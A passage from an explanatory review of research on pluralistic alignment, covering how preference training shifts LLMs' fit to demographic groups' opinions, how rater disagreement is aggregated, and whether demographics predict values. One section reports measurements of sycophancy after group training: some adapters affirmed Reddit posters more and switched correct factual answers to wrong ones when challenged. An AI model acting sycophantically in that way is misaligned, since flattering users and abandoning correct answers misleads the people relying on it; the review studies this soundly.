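Another correction method produced much more even gains. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports how well five models matched groups' answers on OpinionQA before and after a supervised calibration step. On average, the fit improved by 3.3 to 3.5 points for the four age groups and by 2.7 to 3.6 points for the six education groups. This is consistent with the results for adapters, which were also inconclusive on education. Most of the average improvement came from one weak model, OLMo-2-7B,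 whose fit rose by 12 to 15 points in every group, while Claude 3.5's fit hardly changed.

### Possible reasons for the party and gender patterns

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the base models' existing lean explains the party result. Instruction-tuned models tend to favour left-leaning American opinions, so training towards Republican answers has to work against this. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs (2026)* gives some support, finding that models choosing whom to save in an emergency were generally easier to steer towards the option they already preferred.

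With prompting, by contrast, Republicans gained more. Telling the model the user's party raised the match by 3.3 points for Republicans and 1.2 for Democrats. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor (2026)* found a similar asymmetry in six models. Telling a model that a conservative Republican was asking moved its answers 0.060 to 0.092 to the right on the paper's scale, while the corresponding shift to the left was only 0.003 to 0.017. Models that initially leaned further left tended to move further right, with a correlation of 0.80, though this is based on only six models.

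A prompt may work this way because a model that already gives left-leaning answers has less to change when told that the user is a Democrat. But the same reasoning would predict larger Republican gains from training, which is the reverse of what happened. The lean may matter in both cases, but explaining both results also requires some difference between responding to a user and learning from preference pairs.

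The lean explains the gender result even less well, since women gained more although the models had fitted men better. In the moral-choice experiments, Grok 4.1 Fast without its reasoning mode chose to save men about as often as women. Telling the model that it was male changed nothing, but telling it that it was female made it favour women 99% of the time. A model's initial answers may therefore not show how easily it can be shifted in one direction. Nobody has shown that this is why the female adapters gained more.

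### Equal fit, equal gain and the worst-served group

A developer who wants to treat groups fairly could aim for any of three results:

- equal fit, where the adapted models match every group equally well;
- equal gain, where training improves the match by the same amount for every group;
- best worst-group fit, where the worst-served group's match is as high as possible.

These can conflict. The table compares the three methods for the two parties, again averaged over the four models. The differences come from unrounded figures:

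| Method | Democrats | Republicans | Difference in fit | Difference in gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40.5% | 34.9% | 5.6 points | – |
| Prompt | 41.6% | 38.2% | 3.5 points | 2.2 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46.0% | 39.1% | 6.8 points | 1.2 points |
| DPO | 53.4% | 41.7% | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |

Prompting fits the groups most equally, supervised fine-tuning gives them the most equal gains, and DPO gives the worst-served group its best result. DPO also gives both Republicans and Democrats their best match. Choosing prompting over DPO because it is more equal would lower the match by 3.5 points for Republicans and by almost 12 for Democrats.

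*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning (2023)* uses the term "levelling down" for reaching equality by making the better-served group worse off, with no benefit to anyone else. The experiment contains a clear case. When the researchers named the user's gender to Qwen2.5-7B, the match fell from 44.2% to 41.1% for men and from 40.5% to 39.8% for women, which narrowed the gap from 3.7 points to 1.3.

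Requiring equal gains has the same weakness, because a method that improved no group at all would meet the requirement. It also preserves any advantage a group started with. Judging by the worst-served group doesn't reward making other groups worse off, but DPO would score just as well by that standard if Democrats had gained only two points.

Zhao and colleagues argue that unequal gain is not in itself unfair. If one group's answers are further from the base model's, or less consistent across questions, an adapter would learn less from the same number of pairs even if the procedure did nothing to disadvantage that group. They recommend reporting gains by group as a diagnostic, not as a verdict on fairness.

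They didn't measure whether these differences account for the gaps. They suggest a control in which researchers randomly divide respondents into artificial groups that vary in properties such as internal disagreement, then train an adapter for each group. If artificial groups with more internal disagreement also gained less, party or gender itself would be a less likely cause of the gaps. A developer could also compare how well a model matches each group with the best match any model has achieved for that group, much as worst-group training can use regret instead of loss.

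This answer is incomplete. Equal budgets allow a clean comparison between groups, but a developer need not keep them equal in a real product. If Republicans' views are harder to learn from a fixed number of pairs, a developer might conclude that Republicans should get more pairs.

### Changes in sycophancy

Group training can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the survey questions. Zhao and colleagues looked for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the cost of accuracy. They had a reason to suspect it, since an adapter learns to give the opinions that its group likes to hear. They used seven measures from three tests:

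- 1,002 factual questions, asked with and without a hint of what the user believed;
- 1,000 factual questions, each followed by "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?";
- 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of which readers had judged against the author.

A language model rated how much each reply to the Reddit posts affirmed the poster, accepted the poster's account, and hedged. The adapters ran without a persona, and the factual questions mentioned no group. The researchers also filtered the posts to remove clues about the poster, but human checkers could still infer gender or marital status in 18% of the remaining posts and politics in less than 1%.

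DPO with Democratic opinions made replies to the Reddit posts more affirming, and DPO with Republican opinions made them less affirming by a similar amount, so training didn't always make the models more sycophantic. The decrease appeared in all four models and the increase in three. After training, the average ratings on the five-point scale were 2.9 with Democratic opinions and 2.7 with Republican opinions, a modest difference.

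When challenged on factual questions, the Democratic adapters changed a correct answer to a wrong one on about 10% of the questions, compared with 13% for the Republican adapters. A model can thus become warmer towards people who behaved badly while also becoming less likely to abandon correct answers to trivia questions.

Three of the seven measures varied between groups by more than chance would explain: affirmation of the author, switching from correct to incorrect answers, and the overall loss of accuracy after a challenge. For the other four, including how much accuracy a model lost when the user hinted at a wrong answer, the base model mattered more than the group.

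Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall score. Nine of the 52 DPO adapters moved by more than a standard deviation on at least one of the seven measures, but each adapter's average across all seven barely changed.

The ratings of the Reddit posts may not show sycophancy at all. In one post, a man had left work for five hours while his 92-year-old grandmother was in hospital, and his supervisor later accused him of taking advantage. The Democratic adapter's reply blamed the employer, and the Republican adapter's reply defended workplace rules. The most similar item in both training sets was the Pew question about cutting work hours for family, on which the parties' most common answers differ. The resemblance is loose, but the researchers think the adapters may have carried over a moral view about work and family rather than flattered the user.

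Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' style far more than DPO did. All 52 of its adapters hedged less, by more than a full point on the five-point scale, while DPO stayed close to the base models. GPT-OSS-120B had instructions not to hedge in any reply, so supervised fine-tuning probably copied the blunt style along with the opinions. DPO probably did little to favor bluntness because the chosen and rejected replies were equally blunt.

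### Losing the ability to take the other side

A model trained towards one group may also become worse at presenting another group's view on request. Dierking and colleagues tested this mainly with everyday dilemmas that set one cultural value against another, such as individual choice against the needs of the group. They trained models towards one side, then explicitly told them to answer from the other. They counted a question as steerable only if the model answered from each side when told to.

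The models were highly steerable at first and became less so as training went on, with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO alike. With DPO, steerability fell faster at settings that let the model move further from the reference model. It also fell on topics that were absent from training. It fell later in free-form writing, where some models could still argue for the other side's option after they had stopped picking it.

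The share of steerable questions fell from 46% to 31% among the Pew questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. A model that chose at random would score 25%, and one that always gave the same side's answer would score zero.

The researchers then trained the one-sided models only to recognise which answer belonged to which group. On the Pew political questions, steerability rose to 66%, higher than before any training. The models still gave the trained group's answer 90% of the time when the prompt didn't specify a perspective. The recognition prompts resemble the steering prompts, so part of this recovery may come from practice with similar wording.

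It is less clear that one-sided training reduces steerability by destroying recognition. The two fell together on the cultural dilemmas, but on the Pew political questions, recognition rose from 13% to 33% during one-sided training while steerability declined.

This loss matters less for a developer with one adapter per group, who can switch adapters to recover the other perspective. It matters more within a conversation, where a Republican user who asks the Republican adapter how a Democrat would see an issue may get a poor account of it. To improve that account, the developer would need to give the adapter recognition training or send the question to the base model.

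## How much disagreement is lost in practice

The adapters for 13 US groups learned from survey answers already sorted by group and reduced to the most common answer to each question. When a developer instead collects ratings of a model's answers, several people rate the same answer, often differently, and the developer has to turn their ratings into preference pairs. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much that step matters in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*.

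### Ratings from the United States and Germany

The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the two countries to rate 1,761 answers to prompts about gender. One prompt was a question about why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. The answers came from Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, an open model without safety filtering. To get a wider range of answers, the researchers sometimes told the model to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, or to promote equality.

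Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each answer had about three raters on average, and they disagreed in 85.3% of cases.

That figure overstates the conflict, because it counts it as a disagreement when one person chooses "agree" and another "strongly agree". Three people choosing ratings at random would disagree 96% of the time. A stricter measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group measured (women, men, liberals, conservatives, White raters and Black raters), so people disagreed a good deal with members of their own group.

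Groups also differed on average. The odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black participants than for White ones. Germans and Americans didn't differ significantly on any of the five scales.

### Five ways to turn ratings into preference pairs

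To make a preference pair, Ali and colleagues took the answer that participants had rated better on a given scale as the chosen one and the answer they had rated worse as the rejected one. When several people have rated each answer, the result depends on which ratings the developer uses. The researchers compared five methods:

- keep every rating and let each judgment supply its own training pair,
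- average the ratings and round to the nearest point on the scale,
- take the most common rating, breaking ties at random,
- use one rater's rating and ignore the others,
- keep an answer only if all its raters agreed.

If three people rate an answer 1, 1 and 5, taking the most common rating gives 1, taking the rounded average gives 2, and the last method discards the answer.

The researchers used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each version of the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change from the untrained models:

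| Method | Ratings kept per answer | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | About three | −0.242 |
| Average | One | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | One | −0.158 |
| One rater | One | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | One, or none if raters disagreed | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as requiring full consensus. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, and that majority voting and consensus filtering suppress minority perspectives.

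### Whether the disagreement itself helped

Lack of data is a simpler explanation for the poor result with full consensus. Raters were unanimous about only about 15% of the 1,761 answers, or roughly 260. The loss of preference pairs was probably greater, because a pair needs two rated answers to the same prompt. If each answer has a 15% chance of being kept, both are kept only about 2% of the time.

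Ali and colleagues note that requiring full consensus leaves fewer examples, but they didn't match training set sizes or report how many pairs each set contained. A model trained on very few pairs would change little, even if the labels were good.

Noise is a likelier explanation than the number of labels for why averaging did much better than majority vote, since both methods give each answer exactly one label. Three raters with five options will often give three different ratings, and majority vote then picks one of them at random. This would also explain why majority vote was barely better than using a single rater. An average uses all three ratings, so one person's odd judgment has less effect.

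But averaging erases disagreement too. An answer rated 1, 3 and 5 gets the same label as one that everyone rated 3. Since averaging reduced toxicity about as much as keeping every rating, the results support using all the available ratings, but they don't show that preserving disagreement helps. A fairer test would compare the consensus set with a random sample of the same size from the full set of ratings.

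Toxicity scores also don't measure whether minority views survived. A model that politely refused every prompt would score very well. Each model answered at temperature 0, so a view that it would otherwise express 30% of the time might never appear. Keeping every rating in the training data doesn't preserve every view in the answers, because pooled DPO still learns one margin for each pair of answers. To find out how well the models serve the outvoted raters, researchers would have to show those raters the models' answers.

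### Rater groups, rating scales and training algorithms

Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on different groups' ratings, using equal numbers from each group in a comparison. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether each answer showed emotional awareness. Models trained on liberals' ratings passed 4.9 percentage points more often than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings passed 4.6 points more often than those trained on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant.

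It is less clear why the groups' models differed. DPO uses only the order of two ratings, so a group that rated every answer one point higher than another group did would produce the same pairs and the same model. The groups may have ranked some answers differently, or they may just have seen different answers, because each participant rated five chosen at random. The sample's 138 Black participants supplied only about 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

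The scores also don't show that White or liberal raters produce better models, because GPT-4o-mini's scoring may reflect some groups' standards of emotional awareness more closely than others'. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on 50 answers, but a model that had learned Black participants' standard perfectly could still lose points for it. Nobody asked the participants which model they found more emotionally aware.

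To test the effect of the rating scale, the researchers converted the five-point toxicity ratings into coarser ones. Toxicity fell by 0.242 in the models trained on five-point ratings, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. The researchers attribute the larger drop to the extra information in a finer scale, which is plausible. But coarser scales also produce more ties. On a three-point scale, "agree" and "strongly agree" become the same rating, and two answers with the same rating can't form a preference pair. The two-point version also dropped neutral ratings. The five-point models may therefore have had more pairs to learn from.

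The last comparison was between DPO and reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization:

| Training | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on toxicity ratings | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| DPO on emotional awareness ratings | −0.146 | +0.083 |
| DPO on both | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| Group Relative Policy Optimization on both | −0.020 | +0.029 |

DPO did far better than Group Relative Policy Optimization on the same ratings, but this may reflect the rewards more than the algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization needs a reward for every new answer the model writes during training, and participants had rated only a fixed set of answers by another model. DPO can learn directly from such a set.

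The table also weakens the case for preserving disagreement. DPO on emotional awareness ratings, with no toxicity ratings, reduced toxicity by 0.146, almost as much as the 0.158 from DPO on majority-vote toxicity labels. All seven starting models were uncensored, and almost any training that favours their more considerate answers would probably make them less toxic. Differences between ways of handling disagreement could be smaller in a model that was already polite.

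### Views missing from the candidate answers

Handling ratings carefully can't recover a preference that annotators had no chance to express. If all the candidate answers to the grief prompt are secular, a religious annotator can only choose the best secular one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who released the Community Alignment dataset, measured how often this happens by comparing people's choices with answers from 21 language models.

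They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for story ideas or help with talking to one's mother. For most of them, they prepared three short answers that differed along one of two dimensions. Political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found that these dimensions account for much of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey:

- traditional values emphasise religion, family and authority, while secular-rational values emphasise reason and accept social change;
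- survival values put economic and physical security first, while self-expression values put more weight on tolerance, equality and taking part in decisions.

Each prompt had three prepared answers. One leaned toward secular-rational or self-expressive values, one leaned the other way and one was balanced. A fourth answer was the default response from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples designed to be nationally representative. Each person saw 20 prompts with all four answers. Choosing the secular-rational or self-expressive answer scored 1, the balanced answer 0.5 and the opposing answer 0. The researchers averaged each person's scores, excluding choices of the Llama answer.

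People in every country were spread over both dimensions, but when GPT-4o compared each model's own answers with the balanced ones, nearly all the models came out as both secular-rational and self-expressive in English. Some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi, but there was less change in French, Italian and Portuguese. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers align with only 41% of people's preferences, which is the share of people who scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring model.

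People outside the 41% may still like what the models write. Americans chose the default Llama answer 61% of the time, compared with 25% if they had picked at random. Italians chose it 53% of the time, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The 41% figure excludes these choices because the default answer usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, which gave people two options on that side. Including them shifted people's scores towards self-expression, but the scores remained evenly spread between traditional and secular.

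Some of the spread among people is also noise. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on these two dimensions, and after default choices are excluded, the average American has fewer than three choices left on each. Someone who picked three of the prepared answers at random would score below the midpoint 37% of the time, and above it just as often. These averages therefore make people's settled preferences look more varied than they are. This noise doesn't affect the finding that the models all lean the same way.

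That lean limits what annotators can choose. When the models wrote four answers to a prompt at the usual sampling settings, only 15% of the sets contained an answer reflecting traditional values and 30% contained one reflecting survival values. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because it varies the wording more than the values expressed.

### Asking for answers that differ

The researchers' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, which makes each answer in a set less likely to resemble the others. In ordinary sampling, a model writes each answer separately and may produce four similar ones. With this method, the model writes all four together, after the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Neither religion nor security appears in the instruction, but 60% of the resulting sets contained a traditional answer and 53% contained one reflecting survival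 values.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this makes preferences easier to learn. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and built three training sets, using:

- four answers sampled separately from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct,
- the original PRISM answers, which came from 21 models,
- four answers that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote together.

GPT-4o acted as the annotator, choosing the answer that best fitted one of the four values, such as traditional values, and breaking ties at random. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B towards that value with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization. They also tried simply showing the models ten examples.

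With separately sampled answers, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, as would be expected if training had taught them nothing about the value. Using answers from 21 models didn't solve this. When the model wrote the answers together, win rates rose to about 70–90%. They also rose for secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured.

Pooled DPO would fail in the same way on pairs of answers that don't differ on the disputed value. If two answers are equally secular, an annotator who cares only about religion has no reason to prefer either, so the labels split evenly and the margin stays near zero. If annotators choose by something else, such as length, the model learns about length instead.

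The experiment is good evidence that candidate answers limit what a model can learn from training. It doesn't test conflicting values, because each model was trained towards one value at a time and no real person chose between the answers. GPT-4o also judged the final models. Zhang and colleagues defend this by arguing that an imperfect judge can still show how the choice of candidates affects learning. But the win rates don't measure whether religious users would prefer the model trained towards traditional values.

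Community Alignment provides real choices for such a test. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose between three answers that a model wrote together and one default Llama answer. For 44% of comparisons, they also explained their choice. These explanations could help separate conflicts over values from complaints about length or tone, which can't be told apart from the choices alone.

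### Released models before and after training

The audit of 21 models covered only finished systems, so it can't show whether their shared lean came from the pretraining text or from later training. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared versions of four 7-billion-parameter chat models from different stages of training: Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2 DPO, Starling and Zephyr.

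One study tested models on 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in seven countries had answered. It measured how closely each model's answer probabilities matched each country's responses, then how training changed the match with the United States relative to the other six. Every training procedure moved the models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. The match with Brazil, Germany and Australia changed little relative to the match with the United States. Because the measure is relative, it doesn't establish that agreement with Jordan, China or Nigeria fell in absolute terms.

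Three of the four models learned their preferences from GPT-4's judgments and only Llama 2 Chat learned from human ones, so American annotators outvoting others cannot be the whole explanation. A developer can therefore narrow a model's opinions without collecting conflicting labels, by copying the preferences of a model that already leans one way.

Training also widened the gap between dialects. Ryan and colleagues gave the models transcripts of American, Indian and Nigerian English speakers playing a word-guessing game. The original models did about equally badly on all three dialects. Supervised fine-tuning of Mistral, the model behind Zephyr, raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Across the models, the largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to 17.1. Preference training had much less effect than supervised fine-tuning,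 so changing only the DPO stage would have left most of that gap in place.

Newer comparisons distinguish between estimating public opinion and reproducing its variety. A researcher could ask a model what percentage of Russians would choose a strong economy over a good democracy, or could ask it to answer as a Russian 100 times and count the answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports that models make better direct estimates after they are trained as assistants, but that the original models keep more of the variety needed for the repeated answers. The damage from instruction tuning in the Spectrum Tuning experiments fits this pattern. A model's answers can therefore lose minority views even when the model can still estimate how common those views are.

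One explanation in *Emulate or Estimate?* for the lost variety is that training gives the model a single assistant character. When someone asks the model to speak as a Russian voter, it responds as an assistant imitating a Russian voter, so all the voters it imitates sound somewhat alike. A simpler possibility is that training only concentrates probability on fewer answers. Comparing finished models with the original ones doesn't show which explanation is right, and it's also unclear at which stage of training the variety disappears.

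Other research covers variety in general, not just variety of opinion. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites findings that RLHF makes answers more alike, within a single prompt and across different prompts, and that changing the sampling temperature can't undo the loss. But it also cites evidence that preference-trained models keep more variety than others if one counts only good answers. Some of the lost variety is therefore bad writing that developers would want to remove.

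Dierking and colleagues want to avoid losing both kinds together. They point out that training less would leave more variety but give up much of the improvement that developers train for. They propose that the developer set a "pluralism target", a rough mix of perspectives, for each prompt on which people reasonably differ. Training then seeks the highest reward while keeping the model's answers close to that mix. On the grief prompt, for example, a developer might want 70% secular answers and 30% spiritual ones. A factual question would have no target. As with GDPO's belief shares, somebody has to choose the mix, and here they also have to decide which prompts need one.

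### Whether larger models lose less

Most experiments on training with conflicting preferences have used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Zhang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama and found that varied candidate answers are useful at that size too, but their results don't show whether a larger model preserves more disagreement.

A larger model could plausibly lose more of the disagreement or less. It is more flexible, so it could fit the annotators' labels more closely and come nearer to the extreme odds that DPO favours at a low β. But it has also learned more about unusual views, so it may be easier to steer towards one on request, even if its default answers are just as narrow.

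The limited evidence available suggests that size alone doesn't restore variety. The 21 models in the Community Alignment audit ranged from 7 or 8 billion parameters to Llama's 405 billion and included commercial models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet nearly all of them leaned the same way in English. These models date from early 2025 or before, and their makers have since replaced them. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites one study that found trained models give similar answers across a wide range of sizes, and another that found larger models are often less diverse than smaller ones. The second result concerns linguistic variety, so it may not apply to opinions.

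In the Spectrum Tuning experiments, the instruction-tuned models with 12 and 14 billion parameters matched national opinion less well than the one with 8 billion. The three models came from different companies, which used different data and training methods, so the difference may not be due to size.

A better test would train several sizes of one model family on the same preference pairs with the same β, then compare each model with its starting point. It should measure both how often minority views appear by default and how well the model expresses them when asked, since a larger model could do worse on one and better on the other. It should also check that the models had trained to a similar degree. The same number of passes through the data may move a large model further from its reference than a small one, which would make size look more harmful than it is.

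## Whether demographic groups are the right unit

Developers who train on annotator groups usually define the groups by annotators' self-reported age, gender, race, education or country. Anyone with these records can check how well a model serves each group, and the group's members know that they belong to it and can complain. Without Pew's records of respondents' gender, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues could not have found that women gained more than men from group training. Many countries also prohibit discrimination based on attributes of this kind, such as sex, race and religion.

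Critics reply that demographics predict a person's values poorly, and that grouping people by them hides disagreement within each group. For example, the raters Ali and colleagues recruited often disagreed about toxicity with members of their own group. The alternative is to sort people by the preferences they express, into user types that may each include people from every demographic group.

### How much demographics explain

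Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten datasets in which several people rated the same texts. For each dataset, they fitted a regression that gives every text its own baseline, then uses the rater's characteristics to predict how far a rating departs from it. They did the same for votes in the 2012 US presidential election. The table shows some of the results:

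| Judgment | Information about each person | Variance it explained |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 1.4% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Demographics | 2.9% |
| Irony in social media posts | Demographics | 9.1% |
| Social acceptability of behaviour | Demographics | 9.7% |
| Toxicity of online posts | Demographics, attitudes and behaviour | 10.6% |
| Presidential vote | Demographics, attitudes and behaviour | 71.9% |

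Across the ten datasets, raters' characteristics explained 0.5% to 10.6% of the variance. Differences between the texts explained more in every dataset, and 24% to 71% of the variance remained unexplained. Hu and Collier suggest that some of the remainder comes from personality, moral beliefs and life experience. Some must also be error, which no attribute could predict. Their regression omits interactions between attributes, so a more flexible model might explain somewhat more.

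The vote was much more predictable, which Hu and Collier attribute to the polarisation of US politics. But the 71.9% figure doesn't show how well demographics alone would have predicted it, because the regression also used attitudes and behaviour. The experiment with 13 US groups fits the same pattern. Training steered models much further apart by party than by marital status, and party is closer to an opinion than to a demographic attribute.

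### Small effects and opposite majorities

The share of variance explained by group membership can make a difference between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large group prefer answer A. The majorities want opposite answers, yet group membership explains only 4% of the variance in individual choices. If the percentages are 80% and 20%, it explains 36%. For equal numbers of Americans and Russians answering the survey question about democracy and the economy, country explains about 19%.

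Low figures like those for politeness or offensiveness therefore don't rule out real conflicts between groups, but they do show that group-conditioned DPO can be a crude remedy. In the 60–40 example, giving each group its majority's answer would satisfy 60% of people, compared with 50% if everyone got the same answer. Because a low β exaggerates each group's majority, the model would almost always give people their group's majority answer, even though the group label barely predicts what a person wants.

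### Predicting people the model hasn't seen

Naming a person's characteristics in the prompt helps most when those characteristics predict the person's answers well. Across a set of US election survey questions, the best model that Hu and Collier tested captured 81% of the variance their regression could explain. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models' predictions often explained almost none. On rating tasks, naming the characteristics helped most when annotators disagreed often but by small amounts. It helped less when they gave ratings at opposite ends of the scale, where conflicts of values would be more likely. These models date from 2023, so newer ones may do better.

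Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether training would help. They combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment by 2,614 annotators, all in the United States. They then trained Llama 3 8B to predict each annotator's rating, giving it one of four inputs:

- the text alone,
- the text and the annotator's age, gender, race and education,
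- the text and a number identifying the annotator,
- all of this information together.

On new texts rated by annotators from the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little and the annotator's identifying number improved them much more. Using demographics along with the number made no substantial difference. For annotators who weren't in the training data, demographics hardly helped.

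The small gain for familiar annotators came mostly from people whose combination of attributes was unique in the test set. Their description identified a single person, so the model could learn that person's habits. The description brought no consistent gain for people with the most common combinations. Orlikowski and colleagues conclude that the model learned little about how demographics relate to ratings.

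The pattern was the same in the safety ratings, which came from only 104 annotators, and the sentiment ratings, which came from 1,481, so it probably isn't explained by the model seeing too few people. A more important limit is that the researchers had no data on party or religion, which may matter more for contested questions. They also cite conflicting evidence, including a study in which demographics improved predictions and annotator ID numbers made them worse.

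These findings are compatible with the success of the party adapters, because an adapter for Democrats only has to find the most common answer among Democrats. It can do that even if party is a weak predictor of any one Democrat's answers. Demographic training can therefore describe groups fairly well and still be a poor way to personalise a model.

### Written descriptions of a person's values

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) replaces the demographic label with a written description of what a person seems to value. A language model writes this profile from examples of the person's ratings, and the profile is then used to predict other ratings. The profiles retained at least 70% of the useful information about the rater in those examples and contained more information than demographics did. Clustering raters by their profiles also explained more of the variation than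 grouping them by the most predictive demographic attribute.

Profiles have an advantage in this comparison because they come from the person's own judgments. Developers can't write one until the person has rated something, whereas a demographic form takes a minute to fill in. But people can read and dispute their profiles, which they can't do with a list of numbers inside a model. The paper leaves to future work whether people feel well represented by their profiles and whose values the profiles capture badly.

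### Inferring types during training

EM-DPO skips the description and infers user types directly from preference labels. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, combine DPO with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for finding hidden groups. The developer chooses the number of types, $K$, and trains one model for each. Each round has three steps:

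1. Calculate the probability that each annotator belongs to each type.
2. Set each type's share of the population to the average of those probabilities.
3. Train each type's model with DPO on everyone's pairs, weighting a pair by the probability that its annotator belongs to that type.

The first step uses Bayes' rule. For annotator $i$ and type $k$, the probability is

$$\gamma_{i,k}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(\text{label } j)}{\sum_{l}\eta_l\prod_j P_l(\text{label } j)}$$

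where $\eta_k$ is the type's current share and $P_k$ is the probability that the type's model gives to the annotator's choice. As in ordinary DPO, $P_k$ is σ of the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's.

Suppose there are two types, with shares of 60% and 40%, and an annotator has supplied three labels:

| Annotator's choice | Probability under type 1 | Probability under type 2 |
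|---|---|---|
| Spiritual answer to the grief prompt | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Advice to live near one's parents | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Shorter of two recipes | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Product of the three | 0.224 | 0.090 |
| Product times the type's share | 0.134 | 0.036 |

The probability of type 1 is 0.134 divided by 0.170, or about 79%. In the next round of training, each of this annotator's pairs counts 0.79 towards the type 1 model and 0.21 towards the type 2 model. The recipe label lowered the probability of type 1 from 85% to 79%, although that label probably reflects taste more than values. If most labels were about length, EM-DPO would find types of annotator that differ mainly in how long they like answers to be.

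The probabilities move closer to 0 or 1 as an annotator supplies more labels. If each of 32 labels is 1.4 times as likely under type 1, together they are about 47,000 times as likely. When an annotator's type is uncertain, EM-DPO can count their labels toward both types, whereas MaxMin-RLHF assigns each annotator to one. EM-DPO's models need different starting points, because identical models would give every annotator the same probability of belonging to each type. Chidambaram and colleagues get these starting points from a simpler clustering method.

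Two methods from 2024 also learn individual differences from preference labels. According to An and Du, PAL (Pluralistic Alignment Framework) borrows ideal-point models from political science, which place people and options in one space and assume that people prefer the options nearest to them. PAL learns one such space shared by everyone, along with reward functions for individuals or subgroups, and can adapt to a new user from a few examples. Variational preference learning uses a few of a user's comparisons to infer a set of numbers describing that user, which the reward model takes as an extra input. Both methods allow for gradual differences between people. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a spectrum, but argue that a fixed number of types is easier to interpret and to learn from limited data.

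### When labels can reveal the types

Different populations can produce the same anonymous votes, so labels may not reveal which types of annotators exist. Chidambaram and colleagues study this problem using a simple model of reward. Each answer has known features, such as its religious tone, and a person's reward for an answer is the sum of its features, weighted by that person's own weights. They ask whether labels from unlimited annotators would reveal how these weights vary across the population.

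One comparison between two answers from each annotator isn't enough to distinguish opposing preferences from indifference. If half the population weights the answers' features one way and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, every comparison splits 50–50, because $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$. It would also split 50–50 if nobody cared about any of the features.

A choice among three answers can distinguish these populations. Suppose the religious tone of three answers is 1, 0 and −1. In one population nobody cares about tone, and in the other half the people give it a weight of 2 and half a weight of −2. The table shows how often people would choose each answer:

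| Answer | Nobody cares | Population divided |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 33% | 44% |
| Neutral | 33% | 12% |
| Secular | 33% | 44% |

Both populations would still split their votes evenly between any two of these answers. Offering all three reveals which population is divided, because its members rarely choose the neutral one.

The general result comes from a 2012 theorem in econometrics. One choice per annotator identifies the distribution of weights if all of these conditions hold:

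- rewards are weighted sums of known features, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula extended to several answers;
- each annotator picks a favourite from at least three answers;
- the answers' features vary continuously in every direction around zero;
- people's weights are unrelated to the prompts and answers they see;
- very large weights are rare enough, as they are under a normal distribution.

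Real datasets meet these conditions only in part. Community Alignment meets the condition about choices because its annotators picked one answer out of four. PRISM breaks the condition about prompts because participants wrote their own, so religious people may have asked more about religion. The theorem also assumes unlimited annotators and does not establish how many a developer would need.

The paper's abstract makes a broader claim about binary comparisons than this proof supports, because the proof covers only one comparison per annotator. Two labels from the same person can reveal differences that anonymous votes hide, and Shirali and colleagues' correction to DPO relies on this. Chidambaram and colleagues themselves prove that enough varied comparisons from one person determine that person's weights. They consider this impractical because a realistic reward has so many features that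 each person would have to label a huge number of pairs.

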